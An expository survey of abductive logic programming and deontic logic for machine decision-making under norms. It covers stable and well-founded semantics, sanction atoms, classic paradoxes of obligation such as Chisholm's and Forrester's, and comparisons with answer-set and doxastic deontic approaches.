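# Abductive Logic Programming for Machine Decisions Under Norms

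## Rules, assumptions and norms in a logic program

Abductive logic programming is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a computer works backwards from an observation or a goal to assumptions that would make it true. The computer's knowledge is written as a logic program, a set of rules of the form "conclusion if conditions". Some statements in the program are open, meaning that the system may assume them without proof. To explain a wet lawn, the system might assume that it rained. If the goal is to put out a fire, the assumption might be an action for the system to take.

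Norms are rules about what an agent must, must not or may do, so they apply to its goals and actions. A machine that drives a car or decides benefit claims has to act under many norms at once. These norms sometimes conflict, and the people affected may ask which one the machine followed. In a logic program, the rules, the assumptions and the steps between them are all sentences that a person can read. Researchers have therefore tried to use abduction to choose an action under norms, to identify which norm was overridden, and to choose again when the facts change.

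The idea of abduction goes back to the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who divided reasoning into three forms. Kakas, Kowalski and Toni start from this division in *The Role of Abduction in Logic Programming*. Deduction applies a general rule to a case to reach a result. Induction infers the rule from the case and the result. Abduction infers the case from the rule and the result. Peirce considered abduction weak because the reasoner can conclude only that an explanation may be true.

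Logic programming was first applied to law through deduction. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (1986), by Marek Sergot, Robert Kowalski and colleagues, expressed a large part of the 1981 Act as rules, so that a computer could deduce from facts about birth and parentage whether someone was a British citizen. The program applied the law to a case but did not choose actions. *Abductive logic programming* (1992), by Kowalski, Antonis Kakas and Francesca Toni, surveyed the work that added abduction to logic programs. Their later update lists fault diagnosis, computer vision, language understanding and planning among the applications.

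### Facts, rules and the minimal model

A small program is enough to show how a computer gets from rules to conclusions. This one comes from Sergot (2005), in *Minimal models and fixpoint semantics for definite logic programs*, with kitchen words in place of his letters:

```
touched(board, chicken).
contaminated(chicken).
contaminated(X) if touched(X, Y) and contaminated(Y).
```

The top two lines are facts, or rules without conditions. The last line is a general rule that holds for any X and any Y. To find out what follows, we start with an empty set and keep adding every conclusion whose conditions are already in the set. The first round adds the two facts. The second round adds contaminated(board) by the general rule, because the set now contains the statements that the chicken is contaminated and that the board touched it. The third round adds nothing new, so the computation stops with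 the two facts and contaminated(board).

A model of a program is a set of facts that makes every rule true. The set just computed is a model. Adding touched(chicken, board) would give a larger model, since it breaks no rule, but nothing in the program requires that fact. A program without negation has exactly one minimal model, which is contained in all its other models. Any statement not in the minimal model counts as false.

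In mathematical notation a round is an operator T on sets of facts. For a program P and a set I,

T(I) = { A : "A if B₁, …, Bₘ" is an instance of a rule in P, and B₁, …, Bₘ are all in I }.

Maarten van Emden and Kowalski proved that applying T repeatedly, starting from the empty set, leads to the minimal model. As Sergot also shows, that model contains exactly the simple statements that follow from the program in ordinary logic. Two people who start from the same program will therefore reach the same set, and each can check the other's work line by line. In *Obligation as Optimal Goal Satisfaction*, Kowalski and Satoh treat such a program as an agent's beliefs and the program's minimal model as the agent's picture of the world.

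### Conclusions that rest on what is missing

In a program without negation a new fact can only add conclusions. Everyday rules are different. They have exceptions, and nobody who applies a rule first proves that every conceivable exception is absent. Logic programmers deal with this through negation as failure: the condition "not q" holds when there is no way to derive q from the program. A lending rule might read:

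```
may_borrow(X) if member(X) and not suspended(X).
```

If the program's only fact is that Ann is a member, it follows that Ann may borrow. Adding the fact suspended(ann) removes that conclusion, even though nothing has been deleted. Logicians call this kind of reasoning nonmonotonic. It suits rules with exceptions, but a conclusion may rest on a gap in the records, which matters for anyone who later has to defend a decision. If a clerk forgot to enter Ann's suspension, the program still concludes that she may borrow.

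Negation also upsets the mathematics. In ordinary logic the single rule "p if not q" is true in the set {p} and equally true in the set {q}. Neither set contains the other, so both are minimal, and "take the smallest model" no longer picks one out. The set {q} does look wrong, since no rule has q as its conclusion. Sergot makes the complaint precise by asking that every fact in a model be the conclusion of some rule whose conditions hold there, a test that {p} passes and {q} fails. But the test does not help with this pair:

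```
p if not q.
q if not p.
```

Here {p} and {q} both pass. Computing in rounds does not help either, because the result alternates forever. Starting from the empty set, round one gives {p, q} and round two gives the empty set again.

In *The Stable Model Semantics for Logic Programming* (1988), Gelfond and Lifschitz proposed guessing a set of facts, M, and testing whether the program yields M under that guess. The test removes every rule that has a condition "not B" where B is in M, because M blocks that rule. It then deletes the "not" conditions from the remaining rules, because M satisfies them. The resulting program contains no negation, so it has a single minimal model. If that model is M, then M is a stable model.

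The pair "p if not q" and "q if not p" has only four possible guesses, so the test is quick by hand. With {p}, the rule for q is removed and the rule for p becomes the fact p, so the minimal model is {p}, which matches the guess. The guess {q} succeeds in the same way. The empty set fails because both rules become facts and produce {p, q}. The guess {p, q} fails because both rules are removed, which leaves the empty set as the minimal model. The pair therefore has exactly two stable models, {p} and {q}, while the single rule "p if not p" has none.

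Gelfond and Lifschitz thought their semantics did not apply to a program with several stable models, but others later found a use for such programs. Lifschitz recounts in *From Felicitous Models to Answer Set Programming* how software for generating stable models, also called answer sets, became the foundation of a programming method. In answer set programming (ASP), a programmer describes a problem in rules, and a solver computes the answer sets, each a complete picture of the situation. A user can then ask whether a statement holds in at least one answer set or in all of them.

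Van Gelder, Ross and Schlipf (1991) set out the main alternative, the well-founded semantics, in *The well-founded semantics for general logic programs*. It gives every program one model, in which each statement is true, false or undefined. Every statement starts as undefined. Each round marks a statement true if it is the conclusion of a rule whose conditions already hold, and false if no rule can still support it or if rules can support it only circularly. When a round changes nothing, the remaining statements stay undefined. Given the pair of rules "p if not q" and "q if not p", the procedure can't mark p true unless q is already false, and can't mark q false unless p is already true, so both stay undefined.

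*On the Semantics and Complexity of Probabilistic Logic Programs* (Cozman and Mauá, 2017) gives an example in which a person sleeps if not working and not suffering from insomnia, and works if not sleeping. If insomnia is a fact, the person works and does not sleep under both the stable model and the well-founded semantics. Without that fact, the program has two stable models, one in which the person sleeps and one in which the person works. The well-founded model makes insomnia false and leaves sleep and work undefined.

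Any atom that is true or false in the well-founded model has the same value in every stable model, which is why *Answering the "why" in Answer Set Programming* (2018) describes the well-founded model as the more sceptical of the two. But an atom can have the same value in every stable model and still be undefined in the well-founded model. One example is the program with the rules "p if not q", "q if not p" and "r if q and not r". No stable model can contain q, because q would make r depend on its own absence. The only stable model is therefore {p}, but p is undefined in the well-founded model.

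Several stable models give a system that has to act a list of options, but something else must choose among them. An undefined value in the well-founded model marks a question that the rules leave open, which a supervisor may want to see. The well-founded semantics is also more robust. Cozman and Mauá test both semantics on the puzzle of the barber who shaves all and only the villagers who do not shave themselves. The barber's own case reduces to "p if not p", so the program has no stable model, and every answer about the rest of the village is lost too. The well-founded model leaves undecided whether the barber shaves himself, but still contains the fact that he shaves the other villager. A rulebook of several hundred provisions could well contain a similar paradox.

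### Adding assumptions

Everything so far has been a matter of drawing conclusions. Abduction supplies premises. Pereira and Saptawijaya (2016), in *Abduction and Beyond in Logic Programming with Application to Morality*, introduce it with a closed library:

```
closed_library if weekend.
closed_library if not weekend and absent.
absent if strike.
closed_museum if special_visit.
```

Here "absent" means that the librarians have not come to work. The statements weekend, strike and special_visit are the abducibles, which the system may assume without proof. No rule has any of them as its conclusion.

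Someone finds the library shut and wants to know why. The computer looks up the rules that conclude closed_library. One has the single condition weekend, which is abducible, so "it is the weekend" is a solution. The other has two conditions, "not weekend" and absent. The computer can assume "not weekend" directly, but it has to derive absent from another rule, whose condition, strike, is abducible. The second solution is therefore that it is not the weekend and there is a strike. There are no other solutions. The computer does not use the rule about the museum, and neither solution contains anything about special visits.

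The solution lists "it is not the weekend" as a separate item because an abducible starts out neither true nor false, so denying it is as much an assumption as asserting it. Under negation as failure, the computer could have concluded that it is not the weekend simply because the program contains no evidence that it is. *Abduction in Well-Founded Semantics and Generalized Stable Models via Tabled Dual Programs* (Alferes, Pereira and Swift, 2003) includes this treatment of abducibles in its formal definition, in which every abducible that the solution does not mention remains undefined.

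A set of assumptions that yields the observation is acceptable only if it also satisfies every integrity constraint. Pereira and Saptawijaya write these constraints as rules with "false" as their conclusion. If the union has called off the strike, for example, a programmer can add "false if strike", which rules out the solution with the strike and leaves only the one with the weekend. Constraints can express how the world works (no book is both on loan and on the shelf) or what somebody demands of it.

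The general task fits in one line. Let P be the program, A the set of abducibles, and G the goals and integrity constraints together. In the version of Kowalski and Satoh, who restrict P to rules without negation, the task is to find a set Δ of statements from A such that

G is true in the minimal model of P ∪ Δ.

Such a Δ is an abductive solution. Earlier writers separated one-off goals from persistent integrity constraints, but Kowalski and Satoh treat them alike. They require both to be "true in the minimal model", which is stricter than requiring that nothing contradict them. For example, suppose a constraint requires somebody to report every fire, and the program contains a fire but no report. A report would contradict nothing, but the constraint is false until the model contains one. Programs with negation need a different definition because they may lack a unique minimal model. Alferes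 and colleagues use the well-founded model of the program, the chosen assumptions and the constraints together, and require the query to be true and "false" to be false in that model.

Pereira and Saptawijaya also use the well-founded semantics because it lets a system answer a question using only the relevant rules, as in the library example, which did not require considering the museum. Under stable models, the system would have to check that the whole program has a model.

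Most observations have several explanations, some of them poor. Kakas and colleagues give an example in which shoes get wet if the grass is wet, and the grass gets wet if it rained last night or the sprinkler was on. Wet grass would explain the wet shoes but would itself need explaining, so they prefer basic explanations, meaning those that have no further explanation. Rain and the sprinkler together assume more than is needed, which leaves rain alone or the sprinkler alone. Nothing in the program favours either, and later information may rule out the one chosen.

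### Explaining an observation and choosing an action

The same search can find actions as well as explanations. Kowalski and Satoh give an example of each. In the first, smoke appears one unit of time after a fire or a prank, and somebody observes smoke at time 12. Treated as a goal, the observation has two solutions, a fire at time 11 and a prank at time 11. In the second, the program already contains a fire at time 11, a rule that any fire is a threat, and a standing goal that any threat be eliminated less than three units of time after it arises. This goal is initially false in the model, but adding either "eliminate at 12" or "eliminate at 13" makes it true. Both actions are solutions, though Kowalski and Satoh remark that, other things being equal, it is better to deal with a threat sooner.

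Explaining an observation and planning to achieve a goal are formally the same task, since in each case the computer looks for abducibles that make a goal true. They differ in what the abducibles stand for, and the library program can be read both ways unchanged. To a reader at the locked door, "it is not the weekend and there is a strike" is a guess about what has happened. To a union organiser who wants the library shut on a Tuesday, the same solution is a plan, although the organiser can bring about only the strike and not the day of the week.

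The computer cannot distinguish actions within the agent's power from suppositions about the world unless someone has marked which abducibles are which. Kowalski and Satoh allow both kinds in one solution. A decision can therefore include a supposition that nobody has checked, and if the programmer marked the abducibles carelessly, the system could treat its goal as achieved by assuming good weather. A reviewer can at least check for such errors, because the solution includes the assumptions.

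### Obligation, prohibition and permission

Some of an agent's goals are its own, and others come from law, morality or an employer. Philosophers describe the second kind with three terms. An action is obligatory if the agent must do it, forbidden if the agent must not, and permitted if the agent may. Obligation is enough to define the other two. If O p means "p is obligatory" and ¬ means "it is not the case that", then p is forbidden when O ¬p holds and permitted when O ¬p does not hold. Permission in this sense is only the absence of a prohibition. Deontic logic, the study of inferences among such statements, was suspect at first because logic ordinarily deals with truth. A norm can be in force or not, and people can obey or break it, but many philosophers deny that it can be true or false. Jørgensen agreed, but observed that people still draw conclusions from commands, and that these are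 as inescapable as the conclusions of a syllogism. Philosophers call this puzzle Jørgensen's dilemma.

The usual point of comparison is standard deontic logic, which adds the operator O to ordinary propositional logic. Its semantics uses possible worlds: O p is true in a world if p is true in every world where all that is obligatory in the original world has come about. One axiom passes obligation along implications, so that O p and O (p → q) together give O q, and a further rule makes every theorem obligatory. The axiom that causes trouble for decisions has the label D:

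¬(O p ∧ O ¬p).

In words, something and its opposite are never both obligatory. Kowalski and Satoh test this on Sartre's young man in occupied France, who ought to join the Resistance and ought to stay at home with his aged mother. He cannot do both, so the obligation to join implies an obligation not to stay, which contradicts the obligation to stay under D. His predicament becomes a logical contradiction, even though people often face predicaments like it. Kowalski and Satoh therefore drop the operator O and write obligations as goals for abduction to satisfy.

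## How an obligation becomes a goal

A goal in abductive logic programming must be true in every solution, but people and machines often break their obligations. If an obligation became a goal unchanged, the first breach would leave the system with no solution. Kowalski and Satoh avoid this by rewriting each breakable obligation so that its goal also allows a worse alternative, and by ranking the models that satisfy the goals.

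### A ranking kept outside the logic

The abductive task so far has involved the program P, the goals and constraints G, and the set A of statements that the system may assume. Kowalski and Satoh add a preference ordering, written <, where M < M′ means that the model M′ is better than the model M. The ordering is strict, so no model is better than itself, and partial, so two models may be incomparable. Together, ⟨P, G, A, <⟩ is a normative abductive framework. A set Δ of statements from A is a best solution if

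1. G is true in M, the minimal model of P ∪ Δ, and
2. no other set Δ′ from A yields a model M′ in which G is true and M < M′.

A best solution is therefore one that no other solution beats. There may be several, and the agent may choose freely among them. If it runs out of time before finding one, the definition still provides an ideal for judging whatever solution it did find.

A programmer can define the ordering directly on models or derive it from costs, the order of the rules, or priorities among the assumptions. Kowalski and Satoh give the example of colouring a map so that every country has exactly one colour and neighbours differ. Someone who later decides to use as few colours as possible only has to add a cost function, without changing the constraints. The solver can keep the best colouring found so far, drop any partial colouring that is already worse, and stop at any time. In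 deontic logic, the preference for fewer colours would have to be part of the obligations, and Kowalski and Satoh find it hard to see how to express that.

Keeping the ranking separate also makes a decision easier to contest. The framework has distinct places for facts, norms and priorities, so someone can check each for a mistake. But it offers no guidance on choosing the priorities, which contain much of the moral content in several of the puzzles that follow.

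The ordering also defines what the agent ought to do. A framework implies O p if p is true in all best models. Prohibition and permission follow from obligation as before. Suppose the best models are {bus, ticket} and {train, ticket}. The agent ought to have a ticket, and it ought to take the bus or the train, but it has no duty to take the bus. The agent needs only one best model to satisfy the framework, but it has to consider all of them to find out what it ought to do.

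### A worse alternative for every breakable duty

Database designers distinguish between hard constraints, which nothing may violate, and soft constraints, which describe how things should be. In a library, it is a hard constraint that no book is both on loan and available for loan, because that is physically impossible. It is a soft constraint that nobody keeps a book after the return date. Kowalski and Satoh have only hard constraints, so they can't write the second rule as it stands:

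```
false if overdue(Book, T) and has(Person, Book, T).
```

A single late borrower would make this constraint false, whatever the system assumed. Their version specifies what happens if somebody breaks the rule:

```
if overdue(Book, T) and has(Person, Book, T)
then liable_to_fine(Person, Book, T).
```

This constraint can hold without exception. A borrower satisfies it either by returning the book on time or by being liable to a fine for being late. Which is preferable depends on the borrower and the circumstances, so the ordering is used to rank the two.

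In general, a breakable duty p becomes the goal p ∨ s ("p or s"), where s is a sanction atom, a statement that records the violation of a particular norm in the model. The ordering prefers models with p to models with s. Unbreakable duties stay as they are.

The idea is older than logic programming. In 1945 Herbert Bohnert read the command "do a" as short for "either you will do a, or else s", where s is something unpleasant. In 1958 Alan Ross Anderson turned this into a definition of obligation: O p means that, necessarily, if p does not hold, then s does. Anderson used the same s for all duties, so s shows that something has gone wrong but not which duty the agent broke. Kowalski and Satoh use a separate atom for each duty, so the model shows which one was broken. They also move the preference for p over s out of the definition and into the ordering.

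In *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP*, Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues (2025) repeat a common objection to Anderson, that some duties, such as being kind to strangers, carry no sanction. The objection has force if s must name a punishment, but the abductive framework doesn't require that. An atom such as "unkind_to_stranger" would do. Using an actual punishment is risky. One example in Kowalski and Satoh is the goal that anyone who steals is punished at some later time. If a thief is never punished, that goal is false and the framework has no solution. Liability to a fine is safer because it follows from the breach itself, whether or not anyone collects the money.

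A duty can have more than one fallback. Kowalski and Satoh extend their earlier example, in which the agent should eliminate a threat within three units of time. The goal is now to deal with every threat, and rules in the program list three ways to do so: eliminate it, escape from it within five units of time, or submit to it later. A programmer can add another way without changing the goal.

Sanction atoms can also express an explicit permission, which is more than the absence of a prohibition. If one goal is that drivers of vehicles in a park be liable to a fine, the permission for authorised vehicles becomes a second goal, that their drivers not be liable. The two goals contradict each other when an authorised vehicle is in the park, so the rule against vehicles also needs a condition that excludes exceptions.

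### Going to help, and telling

A contrary-to-duty obligation is a duty that arises from the violation of another duty. Such obligations matter for machines, which have to go on acting after something has gone wrong. The standard test case comes from Roderick Chisholm (1963):

- Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
- It ought to be that, if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
- If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
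- He does not go.

The story is consistent, but it becomes contradictory in standard deontic logic. The first two statements have the form O go and O (go → tell), which imply O tell. The last two imply O ¬tell, and axiom D rules out having both. Logicians call the first inference deontic detachment because it starts from what ought to be the case, and the second factual detachment because it starts from what is the case.

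Kowalski and Satoh model the story twice. Their first version has no sanctions:

```
P = { }
G = { go → tell,  ¬go → ¬tell }
A = { go, tell }
M < M′ if go is in M′ but not in M
```

The duty to go appears only in the ordering of models. Two models satisfy the goals, the empty set and {go, tell}, and the second is better because it contains go. The framework therefore implies O go and O tell. A program without negation can't contain "Jones does not go" as a fact, so when Jones fails to go, Kowalski and Satoh delete go from the set of possible assumptions. This leaves only the empty model, which correctly implies O ¬tell.

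It also implies O ¬go. The duty to help has vanished, and the empty model contains no sign that Jones did anything wrong. The second version is better in this respect. Kowalski and Satoh number its sanctions, but descriptive names make it easier to read:

```
P′ = { }
G′ = { go ∨ no_help,
       (go → tell) ∨ no_notice,
       (¬go → ¬tell) ∨ false_notice }
A′ = { go, tell, no_help, no_notice, false_notice }
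M < M′ if M′ contains fewer sanctions than M
```

The best model is {go, tell}, as before. If Jones doesn't go, the best model is {no_help}. O ¬tell still follows, and so does O ¬go, but the model now shows which duty Jones broke. If Jones stays at home and tells his neighbours that he is coming, the best model is {tell, no_help, false_notice}, which includes both breaches. The version without sanctions has no solution in that case, because telling without going makes its second goal false.

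Other logicians have proposed different remedies. One is a two-place operator, O(q/p), for "q is obligatory given p". Another adds time, so that the duty to go lasts until Jones fails to go, and the duty not to tell begins then. Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot objected that some contrary-to-duty obligations involve no change over time. In an example that Gupta and colleagues take from them, a house ought to have no dog. If it has no dog, it ought to have no warning sign, and if it has a dog, it ought to have one. A dog owner is violating the first duty and is obliged to have a sign at the same time.

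*A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) lets a rule yield an obligation only if the obligation is consistent with the facts. In its version of Chisholm's story, a manager ought to review a budget. If she does not review it, her duty to do so no longer follows, but it does follow that she ought not to submit the budget for approval. This is sound advice about what to do next, but the logic drops the original duty as soon as she breaches it, as does the version without sanctions.

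### Gentle murder

Forrester's paradox (1984) is harder because the two duties concern the same act. Killing is forbidden, but anyone who kills ought to kill gently. Suppose Smith kills Jones. Then Smith ought to kill him gently. Killing gently implies killing, and in standard deontic logic, whatever an obligatory act implies is also obligatory. Smith therefore ought to kill Jones, which contradicts the prohibition.

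Kowalski and Satoh again start without sanctions:

```
P = { kill if kill_gently,  kill if kill_violently }
G = { kill → kill_gently,  ¬(kill_gently ∧ kill_violently) }
A = { kill_gently, kill_violently }
M < M′ if kill is in M but not in M′
```

Before anything happens, the best model is empty, and the framework implies O ¬kill. If somebody observes a killing, kill becomes a fact in P. The first goal is then false unless the system assumes kill_gently. The only model is therefore {kill, kill_gently}, and O kill_gently follows.

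If the observation is kill_violently, the program derives kill by its second rule, and the first goal then requires kill_gently. But the second goal excludes kill_gently, because kill_violently is true. Abduction can add statements to the program but can't remove any, so no set of assumptions satisfies both goals. The ordering ranks only models that satisfy the goals, so it can't resolve the conflict.

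The cause is that the two duties have different forms. The duty not to kill is a preference, which an agent can fail to meet. The duty to kill gently is a hard constraint with no alternative, although a killer can break that duty too. The version with sanctions gives each duty its own fallback:

```
G′ = { ¬kill ∨ penalty,
       kill → (kill_gently ∨ severe_penalty),
       ¬(kill_gently ∧ kill_violently) }
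```

Its ordering puts models without penalties first and ranks a severe penalty below an ordinary one. After an observed killing, the best model is {kill, kill_gently, penalty}. After an observed violent killing, it is {kill, kill_violently, penalty, severe_penalty}. A programmer who uses this method has to anticipate violations of secondary duties as well as primary ones, or the system will have no answer when someone's behaviour is at its worst.

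Another weakness of both versions is that the model includes a gentle killing even when the observation is only that Smith killed Jones. This is a plan for the lesser evil if the killing is still to come, but if Smith has already killed Jones, it is a fact assumed in his favour because he ought to have acted that way. The programmer therefore has to separate duties about the future from guesses about the past.

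### Satisfying a duty and deriving one

Kowalski and Satoh think deontic logic should focus mainly on how to satisfy goals rather than on deriving consequences. They support this with two puzzles in which the derived obligations look wrong.

In Alf Ross's paradox (1941), an agent ought to mail a letter. Standard deontic logic then implies that the agent ought to mail it or burn it, because "mail" implies "mail or burn". This makes burning the letter look like a way of complying. In the abductive version, the goals are "mail ∨ sanction" and "¬(mail ∧ burn)", and the ordering prefers models without the sanction. The only best model is {mail}. Since "mail ∨ burn" is true in it, the framework still implies O(mail ∨ burn), but the agent can't comply by burning the letter because "burn" is false in that model. Kowalski and Satoh conclude that the paradox confuses satisfying an obligation with deriving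 one obligation from another.

This is a good answer for an agent that has to act, but it depends on mailing being possible. If the post office is closed and mail is no longer a possible assumption, {sanction} and {sanction, burn} both satisfy the goals, and the ordering ranks neither above the other. A solver could return the second, in which the agent burns the letter. In this framework, burning the letter is bad only because it rules out mailing it. A human clerk would know to keep the letter until the next day, but the program needs another norm or a finer ranking to do the same.

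The Good Samaritan paradox begins with the statement that Jones ought to help Smith, the victim of a robbery. If its form is O (rob ∧ help), then O rob follows, so the robbery ought to happen. Kowalski and Satoh show what the same form does in their framework. With "rob ∧ help" as the goal and both statements as possible assumptions, the only solution assumes both. For an agent able to do either, that is a plan to rob Smith and then help him. They regard this as a mistake in representing the duty, and propose a conditional goal instead:

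```
P = { }
G = { rob → help }
A = { rob, help }
M < M′ if rob is in M but not in M′
```

Three models satisfy the goal, namely { }, {help} and {rob, help}, and the first two are equally good. The framework implies O ¬rob but not O help, since nobody needs help yet. When Smith is robbed, rob becomes a fact, and only {rob, help} remains. The framework then implies O help, as it should, but it also implies O rob.

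Kowalski and Satoh call this last result "undoubtedly unintuitive". They reply that rob is true in every model because it is already a fact, so the agent does not have to bring it about. The solution contains only help. The same reply applies to O ¬go in Chisholm's story and to the result in Forrester's story that Smith ought to kill violently once he has done so.

This reply defends how the system chooses actions, but not the definition of an implied obligation. That definition makes every known fact obligatory, so a list of the agent's obligations would be useless. People affected by a decision often ask what the system was obliged to do, which is a question about consequences. A system could report duties only for statements that are still open, which would remove O rob and keep O help. Kowalski and Satoh add no such filter, so their argument works better for a system that has to act than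 for one that has to explain its duties.

### Norms as constraints that lapse

Gupta and colleagues translate deontic logic directly into answer set programming, without the ordering or the sanctions. Each answer set represents a possible world. The translation uses two kinds of negation. As before, "not p" means that the program can't derive p. The stronger "-p" means that the program derives that p is false. An obligation to do p becomes the constraint "false if not p", which eliminates every answer set without p. A prohibition on p becomes "false if not -p", and a permission becomes "false if -p".

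These constraints only test answer sets and never add anything to them, so no obligation can make its own content true. But a plain constraint, like any hard constraint, leaves no answer set after a breach. Gupta and colleagues therefore give each breakable obligation a form in which it can lapse. For Chisholm's story they write, in the notation used here:

```
ignore_obligation if not go and not ignore_obligation.
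ignore_obligation if -go.
false if go and not tell.
false if -go and not -tell.
-go.
```

The first rule works like "p if not p", which has no stable model. If Jones does not go and no other rule makes ignore_obligation true, the first rule contradicts itself and there is no answer set, so Jones has to go. If the program contains -go, however, the second rule derives ignore_obligation, and the first rule no longer has any effect. The last constraint then requires -tell, so Jones ought not to tell his neighbours that he is coming.

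This agrees with Kowalski and Satoh after the breach but not before it. If the program leaves open whether Jones goes and whether he tells, Gupta and colleagues find two acceptable worlds, one in which he goes and tells and another in which he does neither. Nothing in the program makes the first world better than the second, although they say that it encodes the preference that the abductive approach expresses by ranking worlds. An agent that used the program to choose an action could stay at home, since staying at home cancels the duty to go. The atom ignore_obligation is effectively a sanction atom, because it is true exactly when Jones has broken his duty. A solver that preferred answer sets with fewer such atoms would recover the missing preference.

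In a longer example, John borrows a friend's car and has to return it by noon with the battery as charged as before. The program lists excuses separately from the breaches they excuse. A wrecked car excuses a failure to return it, illness excuses a late return, and lack of money excuses a flat battery. Gupta and colleagues ran such stories in s(CASP), a solver that works backwards from a query. In one, the borrower takes the car at time 0, falls ill at time 8 and returns it at time 14. The solver accepts the story, reports a failure to return the car by noon, and derives that failure from the illness.

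If a borrower who is not ill returns the car equally late, the program has no answer set. The programmer could treat any late return as its own excuse, but then the duty would lapse whenever someone broke it, as it does for Jones. In Gupta and colleagues' encoding of Forrester's puzzle, every world with a killing has a gentle one, so a violent killing also has no answer set, just as in the abductive version without sanctions. The method distinguishes an excused breach from compliance, but an unexcused breach produces the same result as a contradiction in the program.

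The encoding also keeps axiom D, because no answer set can contain both p and -p. If two duties conflict, the program therefore has no answer set unless the programmer has written a rule that lets one override the other.

### Norms that depend on what the agent believes

A norm may apply because of a fact that the agent does not know. Engesser and Ciabattoni (2026) build a logic for this situation in *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* ("doxastic" means concerned with belief). Its basic norms are O(x | c), "x is obligatory given c", and F(x | c), "x is forbidden given c". When c holds, O x follows from the first and F x from the second.

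The system's designer has to list these conditional norms explicitly. Engesser and Ciabattoni reject the simpler form "c → O x" because such an implication is true whenever c is false. In a world without fires, every conditional duty about what to do in a fire would then hold, including absurd ones. Kowalski and Satoh do use ordinary implication in their goals, but there the agent's task is to make the implication true, and the ordering determines which way of doing so is best.

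An obligation in this logic can apply only to a single statement. Engesser and Ciabattoni take the idea partly from Mīmāṃsā, a Sanskrit school of philosophy that held that each command has one goal. Ross's paradox can't arise, because "it is obligatory to mail the letter or burn it" is not a sentence of the language. But a duty that allows a choice, such as to answer a request or refuse it, needs an extra statement like "respond" and a constraint that connects it to the two options. Kowalski and Satoh can write the choice directly as a goal.

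The new logic allows norms about norms, such as a rule that makes it obligatory to forbid smoking wherever drinking is forbidden, but the abductive framework cannot nest obligations. Kowalski and Satoh defend this limit by pointing to SBVR, an industry standard for business rules, in which most rules contain a single obligation that governs the whole sentence. Other rules can often be rewritten in that form. For example, "If an invoice was issued on some date, it is obligatory to pay it within 30 days" becomes "It is obligatory to pay every invoice within 30 days of its issue".

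The condition of a norm can refer to what an agent believes. Engesser and Ciabattoni describe an autonomous car with an emergency vehicle behind it and possibly a cyclist to its right. If the car is unsure whether the cyclist is there, the norm "do not move right if you believe there is a cyclist" does not apply, but the norm "do not move right if you can't rule out a cyclist" does. The logic distinguishes these two norms, and it also distinguishes what is forbidden from what the car believes is forbidden.

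To choose an action, the car adds up the weights of the norms that each action would violate and picks the action with the lowest total. If its beliefs leave several possibilities open, it counts the worst one. Suppose that failing to make way for the emergency vehicle has weight 1 and moving right when there is a cyclist has weight 2. The totals are then:

| Action | Cyclist present | No cyclist | Worst case for a car that is unsure |
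|---|---|---|---|
| Move right | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Do not move right | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If a car is unsure whether there is a cyclist, the best choice given its beliefs is not to move right. If there is no cyclist, moving right would have been better. The logic can therefore represent a decision that was correct given the available information but wrong given the facts. Kowalski and Satoh can't make this distinction because they do not separate the world from the agent's beliefs about it.

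The two verdicts coincide under conditions that Engesser and Ciabattoni call locality and truthfulness. Locality means that the conditions of the norms concern only the agent's own beliefs. It also means that the agent has settled beliefs about which norms exist and about whatever they require or forbid beyond its own decisions. Truthfulness means that the agent's beliefs about matters outside its control are correct, though it need not have a belief about everything. In a local version of the example, the car must move right only if it believes that an emergency vehicle is coming and can rule out a cyclist. An unsure car that does not move right then violates no norm on either view.

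This removes the disagreement by changing the norm. Under the new wording, a car that never checks for cyclists can block an ambulance and still comply. The language cannot express an obligation to believe something, so a designer who wants to prevent such negligence has to require an action, such as scanning the road to the right.

For local problems whose possible decisions all fit the facts, Engesser and Ciabattoni prove that a computer can quickly translate the choice into weighted partial MaxSAT, a standard optimisation problem in which a solver must satisfy all hard constraints and minimise the total weight of the soft constraints it breaks. The translation gives each norm a variable that is true exactly when the agent violates that norm, and a soft constraint that requires the variable to be false. These variables serve the same purpose as sanction atoms, and the weights replace the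 preference ordering. Engesser and Ciabattoni have not yet implemented the translation or measured how it performs on larger problems.

Weights also deal with contrary-to-duty obligations. If Jones goes and tells his neighbours that he is coming, he violates no duty. If he doesn't go, he violates the first duty, and telling them that he is coming violates another. Once he has failed to go, saying nothing is therefore better for any positive weights. When more norms interact, the result depends on the sizes of the weights. Three violations of weight 1 count as worse than one of weight 2, even if the designer considers the single violation graver than any number of the others. A partial ordering can leave such cases undecided, but a sum of weights always compares them, so the designer has to choose the weights with every combination of norms in mind.

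## Choosing an action when norms conflict

An agent may be unable to satisfy all its norms for either of two reasons. One norm may be an exception to another, in which case the rulebook already settles the conflict and the program only has to represent the exception. Or the agent may face a dilemma, in which both norms apply in full and the rulebook gives neither priority. In standard deontic logic, either kind of conflict is a contradiction under axiom D, and since everything follows from a contradiction, everything becomes obligatory. Kowalski and Satoh's framework can represent both exceptions and dilemmas, but they need different encodings, and a programmer who confuses them will get the wrong behaviour.

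### When one norm is an exception to another

The philosopher John Horty took a well-known example from table manners. Diners ought not to eat with their fingers, but a diner who gets cold asparagus ought to eat it with the fingers. A guest with a plate of asparagus faces no dilemma, because the asparagus rule is an exception to the general one. Kowalski and Satoh encode the example like this:

```
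P = { exception if asparagus }
G = { ¬exception → (¬fingers ∨ sanction),
      asparagus → fingers }
A = { fingers, asparagus, sanction }
M < M′ if sanction is in M but not in M′
```

The goal for the general ban includes the usual sanction atom and an extra condition, ¬exception, which switches the ban off when there is asparagus. For simplicity, Kowalski and Satoh make the duty to eat asparagus with the fingers unbreakable. Of the eight possible sets of assumptions, five satisfy the goals, and two of those five contain no sanction: the empty set and {asparagus, fingers}, which gives the model {asparagus, exception, fingers}. The models from these two sets are equally good.

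Many deontic logics would not rank them equally. These logics order possible situations from better to worse, and q is obligatory given p if q holds in all the best situations where p holds. Suppose that nobody eats with their fingers in the best situations overall, but everybody does in the best situations with asparagus. Then no situation with asparagus is among the best overall, and the logic implies that there ought to be no asparagus. In *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics*, Parent (2026) calls this the fallacy of the prohibited exception. An agent that acted on this conclusion would try to prevent asparagus from being served. Kowalski and Satoh avoid the fallacy because one of their best models contains asparagus.

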